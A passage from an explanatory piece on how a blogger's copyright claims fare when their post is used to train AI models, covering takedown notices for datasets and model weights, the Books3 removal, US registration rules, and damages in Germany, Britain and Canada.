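| A dataset on a file-sharing site | The host may remove it. Copies that people have already downloaded remain. |
| A company's private dataset | None. No outside host is storing it for a user. |
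| An open-weight model on a sharing site | The host might remove it, but the mechanic would need grounds to believe that the weights contain the post. |
| A company's own chatbot | Probably none under section 512, which mainly covers material from users. The company may still agree to filter the text. |

In 2023 a Danish anti-piracy group sent a notice that got Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books included in the Pile, removed from the site that hosted it. By then, developers had been downloading it for more than two years.

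An owner who sends a takedown notice may still need to register the work. A user who thinks the removal was a mistake can send a counter-notice, and the host must then restore the material within 14 business days unless the owner starts a legal case. To start one, the mechanic needs a registration, or at least an application if the case goes to the Copyright Claims Board.

Hosts may also have less reason to obey notices now that *Cox* has narrowed their liability for users' infringement. They do not have to obey, and do so largely because ignoring a notice could expose them to that liability.

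### Suing without registration

An author can sue in Britain or Germany without registering. In the United States, section 411 requires registration before a suit, but because of the Berne Convention it applies only to United States works. A mechanic who first published a post in Germany could sue in Ohio without registering it. Section 412 has no such exemption, so the mechanic would still need timely registration to get statutory damages.

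Easier access to court does not necessarily lead to larger awards. Samuelson and Wheatland call the United States an outlier for letting copyright owners choose statutory damages. German courts usually award the fee the parties would reasonably have agreed on, though they have doubled it for photographs published without the photographer's name. Britain has a small-claims procedure for copyright disputes worth up to £10,000, which suits a dispute over a copied blog post but not one over how a company trained a model.

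Canadian courts can award C$500 to C$20,000 per work for commercial infringement, whether or not the author has registered the work. If the company had copied the hub post in Toronto and had no defence, the mechanic could ask for at least C$500, though the court could award less if the total would be grossly out of proportion to the infringement.
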